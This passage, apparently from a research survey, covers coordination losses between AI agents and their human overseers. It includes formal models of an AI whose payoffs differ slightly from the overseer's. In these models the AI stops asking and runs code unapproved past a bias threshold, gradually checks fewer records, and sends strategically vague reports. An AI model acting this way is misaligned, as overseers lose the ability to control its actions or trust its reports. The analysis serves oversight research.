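The shared instruction worked well for live players, and every pairing of four models scored exactly 5. But it also stopped models from using codes that would have worked. In a game with many rounds, where a pair has time to develop a convention, GPT-5.2's average with a copy of itself fell from 83 to 50 and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 96 to 50. The instruction suits partners who have never met and may never meet again. It is also a small prior agreement, since the developers of both agents have to adopt it.

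Labels sometimes give strangers a focal point. In a small card game where the pair must match the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, while the safe option was worth 8. All the programs matched A to 1 and C to 2. In a version where the reverse matching paid more, some programs switched to it while others kept the usual order, and the average fell to 6.48.

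The players in these games come close to having exactly the same goal, because they share one score and neither can gain at the other's expense. But a model may care about more than the score in its prompt. Hayler and colleagues found that the models were strongly averse to accepting a penalty of 5 to remove the wall. The results fit either a mistake about how to maximise the score or a dislike of penalties beyond their effect on the score.

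### Facts that nobody mentions

In Cat and Dog the players can barely communicate. Other experiments let the members of a group talk freely and test whether they mention what matters. In a *hidden-profile* task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are divided among the members. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of such studies with people, which found that groups talked far more about the facts they had in common than about the ones only one member knew. They also reached the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

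For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 of these tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which still has a driveway.

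The researchers first gave three tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often members chose the right answer.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group score, at 67 per cent, which was still 31 points below the same model's score with all the facts.

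To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent's first message include everything it knew. On a sample of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. So the agents could use the facts once they had them, but they hadn't been sharing them. They tended to agree early on the option favoured by the facts they all had, and then stop looking.

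A simple meeting format that required agents to share information worked much better than instructions to be more open. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached 37 per cent when told that their information differed and 47 per cent when told to share everything. The meeting format required each agent to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong, then sum up the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7 to 80 per cent, without telling the agents that their information differed.

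Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven.

Messages did not lower the score and the facts were short, so pairs using the best available rules would have lost little or nothing from having divided information. Nearly all of the gap is therefore convention loss. Park and colleagues' *TeamGym* experiments left that question open, but here the forced disclosure shows how much a better way of communicating would recover.

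The size of the gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 generated most of them, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when some were missing. They didn't select for failure *after* discussion, so the failure to share is a real finding, but 30 per cent is not an estimate of how groups of agents do on ordinary work. The agents also started out not knowing that others had different facts, whereas team theory assumes that everyone knows the information structure. Telling them this improved their performance modestly, which suggests that not knowing it was only part of the problem.

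### Two agents editing the same code

Joint programming is closer to the work that AI agents do now. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each task has two features that are compatible but affect overlapping code. Two agents each implement one feature in their own copy of the code, and they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

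Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. A single agent writing both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs that could communicate did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did reduce the number of conflicting edits. When an agent stated a plan in the first turn, 29 per cent of pairs had conflicts, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case the agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

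Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and sorted them by cause. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent the agents failed to exchange information or left questions unanswered. A partner can't easily detect a broken promise, because each agent sees only its own copy of the code. The researchers suggest that agents exchange information a partner can check, such as the exact definition of a function.

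The agents' goals are less clearly the same here than in the hidden-profile tasks. The pair gets a joint score, but each agent sees only the description of its own feature and must get that feature into the merged code. An agent that overwrites its partner's work may have misunderstood the plan, or it may be putting its own feature first. A solo agent has all the information and is responsible for both features, so the drop from solo to paired work can't be attributed entirely to divided information or poor conventions.

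### People who get advice from an AI

In most experiments on human-AI pairs, a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, pairs scored about 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (Hedges' $g$), but about 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone.

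That second comparison gives a lower bound on the convention loss. A person who sees the AI's answer can always copy it or ignore it, so the team optimum is at least as high as the better partner's score, provided that the person knows which partner is better. A pair that scores below the better partner is following a worse rule than always copying the AI or always ignoring it.

When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment in the review used the same design for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that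 people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In the bird task, the people and the AI must each have contributed knowledge the other lacked.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same, with pairs beating people alone by 0.53 and trailing the better partner by 0.35. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

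Only 171 of those results report how the AI scored on its own, so the comparison with the better partner rests on a small part of the evidence. That comparison also slightly overstates the shortfall, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited from luck, while the pair's score isn't selected this way.

These studies are limited evidence about teams with a shared goal because they mostly test one member, the person. The AI usually gives its prediction and stops, so it can't adapt to how the person interprets it. Nobody checks that the person wants only accuracy, either. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, perhaps because they had less relevant skill or wanted to finish quickly.

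### How much information goes unused

A low score doesn't show whether a pair lacked information or failed to use it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to separate the two. It considers a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees only one signal, such as an AI's predictions, and knows how that signal relates to the truth. The signal's value is how much better this decision-maker would do with it than with nothing. A person's own decisions can also be the signal. If they reflect what she noticed, this decision-maker can extract that information from them, even if she drew poor conclusions from it.

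They applied this method to an earlier study in which over 5,000 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, both before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The benchmark for full information combined the AI's predictions, the people's first judgements and seven visible features of each video. The AI's predictions alone provided about 65 per cent of the total value, and the people's first judgements about 15 per cent. Their judgements after seeing the AI's prediction provided only about 30 per cent.

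Their answers left out much of what the AI had told them. They can't have performed better than that 30 per cent on the same scale, since an ideal reader could always just follow their answers. By this measure, the pair lost at least 35 per cent of the total value by not simply adopting the AI's predictions, and at least 70 per cent compared with an ideal use of all the available information.

The people and the AI also missed different things. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to the people's judgements than to the AI's predictions, while the reverse was true of knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin. Guo and colleagues similarly found that radiologists' reports on chest X-rays and AI models each contained useful information that the other lacked.

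The researchers then tested whether such information helps in practice. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's help. Participants could see six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two by changing their names and scales. One AI used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could interpret. Both AIs had average errors of about 14 per cent, so they differed mainly in how much they could add to what people already knew.

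An ideal user would have cut the average error by 4.6 percentage points with the first AI and 2.0 with the second, beyond what people's own estimates allowed. The participants' error fell by 6.2 points with the first and 6.0 with the second. The difference between the AIs was therefore 0.3 points instead of 2.6, so participants left most of the first AI's advantage unused. Their error with the first AI fell by 6.9 points when the researchers highlighted the features that gave it information people tended to lack. A standard explanation, which showed how each feature affected the prediction, worked no better than no explanation.

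*ComplLLM* (2026) builds on this by training language models to point out information that decision-makers have left unused.

The method measures information that never influenced a decision, but it doesn't show why. A participant who ignored the AI might not have understood or trusted it, or might not have cared enough to revise her estimate. The ideal decision-maker also knows exactly how reliable each signal is, which real partners have to learn.

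### Lies between people with aligned interests

An honest message seems likely when both the sender and the receiver would gain from it. In *cheap-talk* experiments, one person knows something and sends a message about it to another, who then decides what to do. The message costs nothing to send, and the receiver can't verify it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, people shared less as their interests diverged, but often still shared more than theory predicts for self-interested players.

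Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Information Transmission and Social Preferences*, found more miscommunication than those earlier studies did. Senders deceived receivers both when their interests conflicted and when they didn't, though some participants seemed to dislike lying. Cabrales and colleagues explain the deception by arguing that senders also cared about how the money was distributed, and that some would rather lie than let the receiver earn more than they did.

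An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest message earns the sender 5 and the receiver 9, and a lie earns them 4 each. Both earn more from honesty, so their interests are aligned in the usual sense. But suppose the sender also loses $\alpha$ in satisfaction for every unit the receiver earns above her own payoff. Honesty is then worth $5 - 4\alpha$ to her and lying is worth 4, so she lies if $\alpha$ is above one quarter. If lying also feels as bad to her as losing 1, she lies only if $\alpha$ is above one half.

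This sender understands the game and gets what she prefers, so she isn't failing to coordinate. Her message is evidence about people with aligned interests, which is a weaker condition than having a common payoff. If the experimenter had paid both players the same amount in every outcome, neither could have got ahead of the other, and she wouldn't have had this reason to lie.

Identical payments don't guarantee a common goal, because people also care about things the experimenter doesn't pay for, such as effort. Suppose two partners each receive £10 if a report is correct, and one of them can check it. Checking raises the chance that it is correct by 20 percentage points, which is worth £2 to each partner. If the checker would need £3 to make the effort worthwhile, she won't check, even though the pair's combined gain of £4 would outweigh her effort. If the report then contains an error,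 an experimenter who looks only at the payments might wrongly blame poor coordination.

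## What happens when the goals differ slightly and the information is fixed?

An AI trained to share its overseer's goal may end up with a slightly different one. If someone chooses both agents' rules together to suit the AI's goal, the overseer's misalignment loss is at most twice the largest gap between the two payoffs. But if each agent chooses its own rule, even a small gap can ruin the outcome.

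### A bound on the loss

Let $u_H$ be the overseer's payoff and $u_A$ the AI's, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the state and whatever the two agents do. For any pair of rules, the expected payoffs $V_H$ and $V_A$ then differ by at most $\varepsilon$ too. Let $\delta^*$ be the pair of rules that is best for the overseer and $\hat\delta$ the pair that is best for the AI. Then

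$$V_H(\hat\delta)\ \ge\ V_A(\hat\delta)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V_A(\delta^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V_H(\delta^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps replace one payoff with the other, which changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$ each time. The middle step holds because $\hat\delta$ is the best pair of rules for the AI. So if both agents follow the rules that are best for the AI, the overseer loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

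The overseer can lose twice the amount by which her payoffs differ from the AI's. Suppose one plan is worth 2 to her and another is worth 0, while the AI values both at 1. Their payoffs differ by 1 for each plan. The AI is indifferent between the plans, so it may pick the second, and she then loses 2.

Adding a constant to the AI's payoff doesn't change any of its choices, so we can pick the constant that makes $\varepsilon$ smallest. But the payoffs must be close for every outcome, including rare ones. If the AI puts a value of 100 on one strange outcome that the overseer would hate, rules chosen for the AI's payoff will steer towards it, even if the two agree about everything else.

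Small differences can also add up over a long task. *The Oversight Game* considers an AI and a human whose rewards at each step both lie within $\kappa$ of a shared reward. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, their total payoffs can differ by up to $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. When the AI gains by acting alone in some situation instead of asking, the human can therefore lose up to

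$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $400\kappa$, or 200 times the largest possible difference between their rewards at a single step. That is a worst case, and the outcome was much better in the same work's simulation. An AI and a simulated human learned separately, with different private costs for asking and overseeing, and still reached a pair of policies with no safety violations.

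### Close goals and distant equilibria

In practice, the AI and the overseer may each choose their own rule. If they start at the overseer's team optimum, she can't gain by changing her rule. The AI can gain at most $2\varepsilon$, because its change can't raise her payoff and the two payoffs are always within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The team optimum is therefore a *$2\varepsilon$-equilibrium*, a pair of rules from which neither agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing its own rule alone. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove a version for any two games whose payoffs are close.

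An agent that takes every small gain may still leave the team optimum, and the pair can end up far from it. Suppose an AI and its overseer each decide how many of 100 records to check, starting from the top of the list. Both receive a payoff equal to the number of records they both check, minus 0.1 for each record that only one of them checks. The AI also gets 1.2 if it checks exactly one record fewer than the overseer. Subtracting 0.6 from the AI's payoff in every case leaves the two payoffs within 0.6 of each other, so $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

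The team optimum is for both to check all 100. From there, the AI can gain 0.1 by checking 99. The overseer then does best to check 99 as well, so the AI drops to 98, and so on. The process stops only at the game's one Nash equilibrium, where both check nothing and the overseer has lost all 100 because of a disagreement worth about 1.

If someone chose both rules to suit the AI, the AI would check 99 records and the overseer would check 100, and she would lose only 1.1. The large loss comes from each agent responding to the other. An AI that ignored gains as small as 0.1 would avoid that loss.

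*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the reassuring half of this result to longer interactions. It studies games in which a single function tracks, to within some error, how much each agent gains by changing its own policy. Policies that maximise this function form an approximate equilibrium with the same error. When the agents nearly share a goal, the error is at most proportional to how far their goals depart from the shared one. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) applies the same result to agents that act continuously. Neither paper's result implies that every exact equilibrium is close to the team optimum.

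### An AI that likes running code

In the File Deletion Game, a bias can have no effect until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the AI gets a private benefit $b$ whenever the code runs, on top of the payoff that Garber and colleagues gave both agents. The overseer still plays her part of the team optimum, approving only on version 2.0. The figures for this biased AI and the one in the delivery example below are new calculations.

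With legacy code, the AI gets $1+b$ on average if it runs the code, $(b-1)/2$ if it asks and 0 if it stops, so running is best when $b$ is above −1. With modern code, it gets $b$ if it runs the code, $(5+b)/2$ if it asks and 0 if it stops, so asking is best when $b$ is between −5 and 5.

| Private benefit $b$ | Legacy code | Modern code | Overseer's payoff | Misalignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
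| Below −5 | Stops | Stops | 0 | 7/4 |
| −5 to −1 | Stops | Asks | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| −1 to 5 | Runs | Asks | 7/4 | 0 |
| Above 5 | Runs | Runs | 1/2 | 5/4 |

An AI with $b = 4$ behaves exactly like one that shares the overseer's goal, even though it values running the code almost as much as she values the best possible result. When $b$ exceeds 5, the AI stops asking and runs everything, and her payoff drops abruptly from 7/4 to 1/2.

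The threshold is 5 because running modern code without asking changes the outcome only on version 1.0, where the code crashes the computer. The crash lowers the AI's payoff by 5, and running the code adds $b$. Just above the threshold, the AI runs the code in an extra quarter of cases. Each time, its private gain is about 5 and the overseer loses 5.

A reluctant AI changes its behaviour at a smaller difference in goals than an eager one does. If its dislike of running code is slightly greater than 1, it stops running legacy code, because legacy code is worth only 1 on average.

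The general bound is loose here. The two payoffs differ by $b$ when the code runs and by 0 when it doesn't, so after the best adjustment $\varepsilon$ is $|b|/2$ and the bound is $|b|$. At $b = 4$, the bound is 4, but the actual loss is 0.

The tolerance also depends on the convention. If the overseer approves only on version 1.0, as in the legacy convention, the AI stops asking about legacy code once $b$ exceeds 1. The better convention therefore still works with up to five times as much eagerness.

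A designer who doesn't know $b$ faces a gradual risk instead of a sudden one. If $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2, it has a one in four chance of being below −1, so the expected misalignment loss is 1/8. Narrowing the range to between −1 and 1 would eliminate the loss.

### An AI that prefers later deliveries

In the delivery example, the AI can shift its action by any amount, so even a tiny bias changes what it does. Suppose it aims for a delivery time of $\theta_A + b$ instead of $\theta_A$, and both agents know $b$. The AI now minimises

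$$(x-\theta_A-b)^2+(y-\theta_H)^2+k(x-y)^2,$$

while the overseer still minimises the original loss. Each sees only its own $\theta$, as before, and the two are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The first-order conditions are

$$(1+k)x=\theta_A+b+kE[y],\qquad (1+k)y=\theta_H+kE[x].$$

Averaging them gives the mean delivery time and the mean staff time. The equilibrium rules are

$$x=\frac{\theta_A}{1+k}+\frac{1+k}{1+2k}\,b,\qquad y=\frac{\theta_H}{1+k}+\frac{k}{1+2k}\,b.$$

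Both agents respond to their own signals exactly as they did under a shared goal, but their average times shift. If $k = 1$ and the AI's preferred delivery time is an hour later, deliveries come 40 minutes later on average and the staff come 20 minutes later.

Substituting these rules into the overseer's loss gives

$$\frac{2\sigma^2k}{1+k}+\frac{b^2(1+k)}{1+2k}.$$

The first term is her loss under a shared goal, which includes the information loss, and the second is the misalignment loss. No term combines $b$ with $\sigma^2$, because the bias only moves the averages and the signals only cause variation around them. Pooling the information would lower the first term to $2\sigma^2k/(1+2k)$ and leave the second unchanged.

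The misalignment loss grows with the square of $b$, so halving the bias cuts the loss to a quarter. At the team optimum, a slight shift in either action barely affects the overseer's loss, because if it could produce a first-order gain, the rules wouldn't be optimal. With $k = \sigma^2 = 1$, a bias of six minutes adds 0.007 to her expected loss, while a bias of an hour adds 0.667. The misalignment loss equals the information loss of 1/3 when $b$ is about 0.71, or 42 minutes.

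The overseer would do better if she could commit to her original rule instead of adjusting to the bias. When $b = k = 1$, the AI would then deliver 30 minutes late on average instead of 40, and the misalignment loss would be 1/2 instead of 2/3. In general, this loss would be $b^2/(1+k)$, and no other commitment would lower it further. But she would be tempted to break the commitment, because once she expects the delivery to be 30 minutes late, she could lower her loss by bringing the staff in 15 minutes later. An AI that foresees this will deliver later still.

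### Different goals, same best replies

The overseer's adjustment backfires because it makes her behave exactly as if she had the AI's goal. She and the AI differ only in how they value the delivery time, which she doesn't control, so the difference doesn't affect her best reply. The equilibrium is therefore the pair of rules that minimises the AI's loss.

This is an example of a *potential game*, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever only that agent changes its action. In a *Bayesian potential game*, this is true in every state. Ui uses these games to extend team theory to agents with different goals. A Bayesian potential game has the same equilibria as a team whose common payoff is the potential, whatever the information structure.

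Radner's methods therefore still work if the potential replaces the common payoff. Under the conditions of his theorem, any pair of rules that passes the first-order test maximises the expected potential. In his quadratic case with normal signals, the equilibrium is again unique and its rules are linear.

Ui shows that a game with quadratic payoffs has a potential if each agent's action changes the other's marginal payoff by the same amount. The delivery example meets this condition because both agents lose $k(x-y)^2$ from a mismatch. The File Deletion Game with a private benefit doesn't have an exact potential, because whether the AI gets its bonus can depend on what both agents do.

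Maximising the potential need not be good for either agent. In one of Ui's examples, the members of a firm share the value they produce equally, but each bears the full cost of his or her own effort. Take two members, with a value of 4 for each unit of effort and a private cost equal to the square of the effort. The potential is

$$2(a_1+a_2)-a_1^2-a_2^2,$$

which is highest when each puts in one unit. Each then gets 3. If both put in two units, each would get 4, but either could gain by cutting back, because half the value of the extra effort goes to the other.

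Candogan and colleagues explain this by splitting any finite game into three parts. One part behaves like a game with a common payoff, and another captures conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors. The third, which they call nonstrategic, is what an agent gains or loses from the others' actions regardless of its own. Changing this part doesn't change the equilibria, but it can change how good they are for the agents. In the delivery example, the AI's bias is nonstrategic for the overseer, so it can hurt her without changing how she replies.

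Some differences in how strongly an AI and its overseer care about their shared goal don't affect coordination. Ui shows that multiplying an agent's payoff by a positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged, even if the number depends on what that agent has observed. For example, an AI that cares ten times as much about the whole schedule when it sees heavy traffic would still follow the same rule.

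Linear rules don't require a potential either. *Equilibrium Solutions in Two-Person Quadratic Decision Problems with Static Information Structures* (Başar, 1975) covers two agents with different quadratic goals, including complete opponents. If each agent controls one number, a unique equilibrium exists whenever the product of their reactions to each other is less than 1 in absolute value. In the delivery example, each agent moves by $k/(1+k)$ when it expects the other to move by 1, so the condition holds for every $k$. With normally distributed signals and linear observations, the equilibrium rules are linear.

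### When better information starts to do harm

Better information never hurts two agents who share a goal and follow the best rules. Ui points out that this guarantee fails when their goals differ. If someone chooses both rules to suit the AI, the $2\varepsilon$ bound limits the damage, so new information still helps the overseer if it raises the team optimum by more than $2\varepsilon$. If it raises the optimum by less, or the agents choose their rules separately, she may end up worse off.

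Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, explain when this happens in a large population of identical agents with quadratic payoffs and normal signals. Each agent sees a private signal about the state and a public signal that everyone sees. They compare two numbers:

- The *equilibrium degree of coordination*, $\alpha$, is how far an agent's best action moves when it expects the average action to move by one unit.
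- The *socially optimal degree of coordination*, $\alpha^*$, is the value of $\alpha$ that would lead agents to make the best use of their information, as judged by their average payoff.

$\alpha^*$ is based on a team optimum, in which the agents choose their rules together but can't share their private signals. A higher $\alpha$ makes agents rely more on the public signal, because that signal helps them predict one another. Their actions become more alike, but errors in the public signal then move everyone in the same direction. $\alpha^*$ is therefore higher when differences between agents' actions do more harm relative to shared errors.

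Angeletos and Pavan sort economies into three classes:

| Class | Effect of better information |
|---|---|
| Agents act efficiently with full information, and $\alpha=\alpha^*$ | Private and public information both help |
| Agents act efficiently with full information, but $\alpha\neq\alpha^*$ | Public information can hurt if $\alpha$ is too high, and private information can hurt if it is too low |
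| Agents act inefficiently even with full information | Both can hurt |

A team is in the top row. The best-known example for the middle row is in *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002). Each agent wants its action to be close to the state $\theta$ and to everyone else's action, with weights $1-r$ and $r$. The contest to be close to others is zero-sum, so only closeness to the state affects the average payoff. Here $\alpha = r$ and $\alpha^* = 0$.

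The table shows the case $r = 3/4$, calculated from their equilibrium rule. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and each private signal has a precision of 1. The loss is the average squared distance between an agent's action and the state.

| Precision of public signal | Equilibrium weight on it | Best weight | Loss in equilibrium | Loss with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
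| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A poor public signal raises the loss by a third, even though every agent knows exactly how poor it is. The agents give it three times as much weight as they should because each expects the others to follow it. If they weighted it correctly, the signal would lower the loss to 0.89.

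In this model, a public signal leaves the agents worse off than having none only if its precision is below $2r-1$ times that of a private signal. This can happen only when $r$ is above one half, and a public signal at least as precise as the private ones always helps. Svensson (2005) argued in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Morris and Shin, that their model actually favours transparency. Ui finds similar harm in a two-agent version of the game, again only when matching the other agent counts for more than half.

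Those agents are alike, whereas an AI and its overseer control and see different things. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that differences in how agents are connected can be enough to reverse the effect of information on their total payoff.

### An AI that overreacts

In the bottom row of Angeletos and Pavan's classification, better information can do harm even if nobody cares about matching anyone else. In one of their examples, investors put an amount $k$ into projects whose private return depends on $\theta$, but a fraction $\lambda$ of that return comes at other people's expense. Each investor does best to set $k$ equal to the estimated $\theta$. If $\theta$ averages zero, the social gain over investing nothing is $(1/2-\lambda)$ times the variance of those estimates. Better information makes the estimates vary more, so it does harm whenever $\lambda$ is above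 one half, which is when investors respond to news more than twice as strongly as they should.

The same threshold appears in the delivery example if the AI overreacts to traffic. Suppose it aims for $m\theta_A$ instead of $\theta_A$, and the overseer knows $m$. Traffic information could reach nobody, only the AI, or both agents through an automatic feed that the AI can't distort. The overseer always sees the rota and the AI never does. With $k = \sigma^2 = 1$, the first-order conditions give her these expected losses:

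| Who sees the traffic | $m=1$ | $m=1.5$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Only the AI | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Both | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

At $m = 1$, the AI shares the overseer's goal, and her loss falls if the AI can see the traffic and falls further if she can see it too. At $m = 1.5$, the information still helps her, but less. At $m = 2$, her loss is the same in all three cases. Above $m = 2$, she does best if neither of them can see the traffic and worst if both can. When she sees heavy traffic, she brings the staff in later to meet a delivery that will be too late, and the AI responds by delaying it even more.

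The crossover is at $m = 2$ for every positive $k$. A constant bias behaves differently. In the earlier example, pooling information was worth the same for every value of $b$. Angeletos and Pavan likewise find that a constant gap between what agents do and what would be best for them creates no new way for information to do harm. An overseer deciding how much an AI should see therefore needs to know how the AI's goal differs from hers. For example, she can safely give the traffic data to an AI that always prefers deliveries an hour later, but not to one that wants to triple every delay.

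## What happens when a slightly biased AI must report what it knows?

An AI that always prefers deliveries an hour later than the overseer does could safely see the traffic data, but in that example an automatic feed also gave her the data. Often she can learn what the AI has seen only from its reports. Even a small constant bias then makes those reports vague, and she can lose much more from the vagueness than from the bias itself.

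### Why exact reports fail

Suppose an AI has examined a new program and knows how many hours of testing it needs. Any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The overseer sets the number of hours and wants exactly as many as the program needs, while the AI always wants one hour more. The AI can send her any message, but she can't check whether it is true.

If the overseer took exact reports at face value, the AI would add an hour to each. If she learned to subtract an hour, it would add two. No reporting scheme that reveals the exact number of hours can last, because the AI always wants her to believe that the program needs slightly more testing than it does.

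Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this problem for an informed sender and a receiver who decides. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

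To find the intervals, we divide the hours by 100, so that the state $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The overseer chooses $a$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$. The AI loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, where its bias $b$ is 0.01. The intervals have boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. When the AI names an interval, the overseer does best by choosing its midpoint.

An AI that sees a state exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If it strictly preferred the higher one, so would an AI that saw a state just below the boundary, and it would misreport. Its ideal action, $t_i + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

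$$t_i + b = \frac12\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b,$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before. The lengths must add up to 1, which makes the first one $1/N - 2b(N-1)$. This is positive only if $2bN(N-1)$ is below 1. At $b = 0.01$ that expression is 0.84 for seven intervals and 1.12 for eight, so the AI can use at most seven.

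The boundaries are at 2.3, 8.6, 18.9, 33.1, 51.4 and 73.7 hours. The lowest range is 2.3 hours wide and the highest is 26.3. If the program needs 50 hours, the AI would like 51. If it names the correct range, the overseer schedules 42.3 hours, which is 8.7 too few for the AI. If it names the next range up, she schedules 62.6, which is 11.6 too many, so the AI prefers to tell the truth.

### The loss from vague reports

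Within an interval of length $\ell$, the overseer's average squared error is $\ell^2/12$, and the state falls in that interval with probability $\ell$. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of $\ell^3/12$ over the intervals. Substituting the lengths gives

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is what she would lose with $N$ equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. With $b = 0.01$ and $N = 7$, the terms are 0.0017 and 0.0016, which add up to 0.0033.

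If the AI set the hours itself, it would add 0.01 every time and she would lose only $b^2 = 0.0001$, 33 times less than when it reports. The typical error (the root mean square) is 5.7 hours when the AI reports and 1 hour when it decides.

When $b$ is small, the largest possible $N$ is close to $1/\sqrt{2b}$. Each of the two terms is then about $b/6$, so the overseer's loss from reporting is about $b/3$. Halving the bias halves this loss, but would cut the loss from letting the AI decide to a quarter, as in the delivery example. With no bias, the AI could report exact numbers and she would lose nothing. All of the $b/3$ is therefore misalignment loss, even though it comes from information she doesn't receive.

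The AI's vagueness also raises its own expected loss to $0.0033 + b^2$, from the $b^2$ it would face if it could commit to reporting exactly and letting the overseer decide. Both would gain from exact reports, but in this model the AI cannot credibly promise them.

A better procedure for exchanging messages hardly helps. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses an earlier result by Goltsman and colleagues about a neutral mediator, who hears the AI in confidence and recommends an action to the overseer. Even with the best mediator, the overseer's loss is $b(1-b)/3$, which is also 0.0033 at $b = 0.01$.

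These figures assume that the pair uses as many intervals as possible. Coarser equilibria also exist, including one in which the AI's messages mean nothing and the overseer ignores them, which gives a loss of $1/12$, or 0.083. Jain and Roy show that both sides prefer the finest equilibrium, so it is natural to expect it. But *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) warns that a pair can get stuck in an uninformative equilibrium, since neither side can start an informative exchange alone. The pair avoids this risk if the AI makes the decision.

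### What language models do in this game

*Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight language models as senders in this game, with biases from 0.01 to 0.12. Each model received the state, its bias and the payoff rule. Under ordinary prompts, the models usually announced the state plus their bias. At $b = 0.01$, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows that the models do this can subtract the bias and recover the state, so the overseer would lose almost nothing.

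The stronger models could produce the equilibrium when they were told how many intervals they had. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning never named a correct interval.

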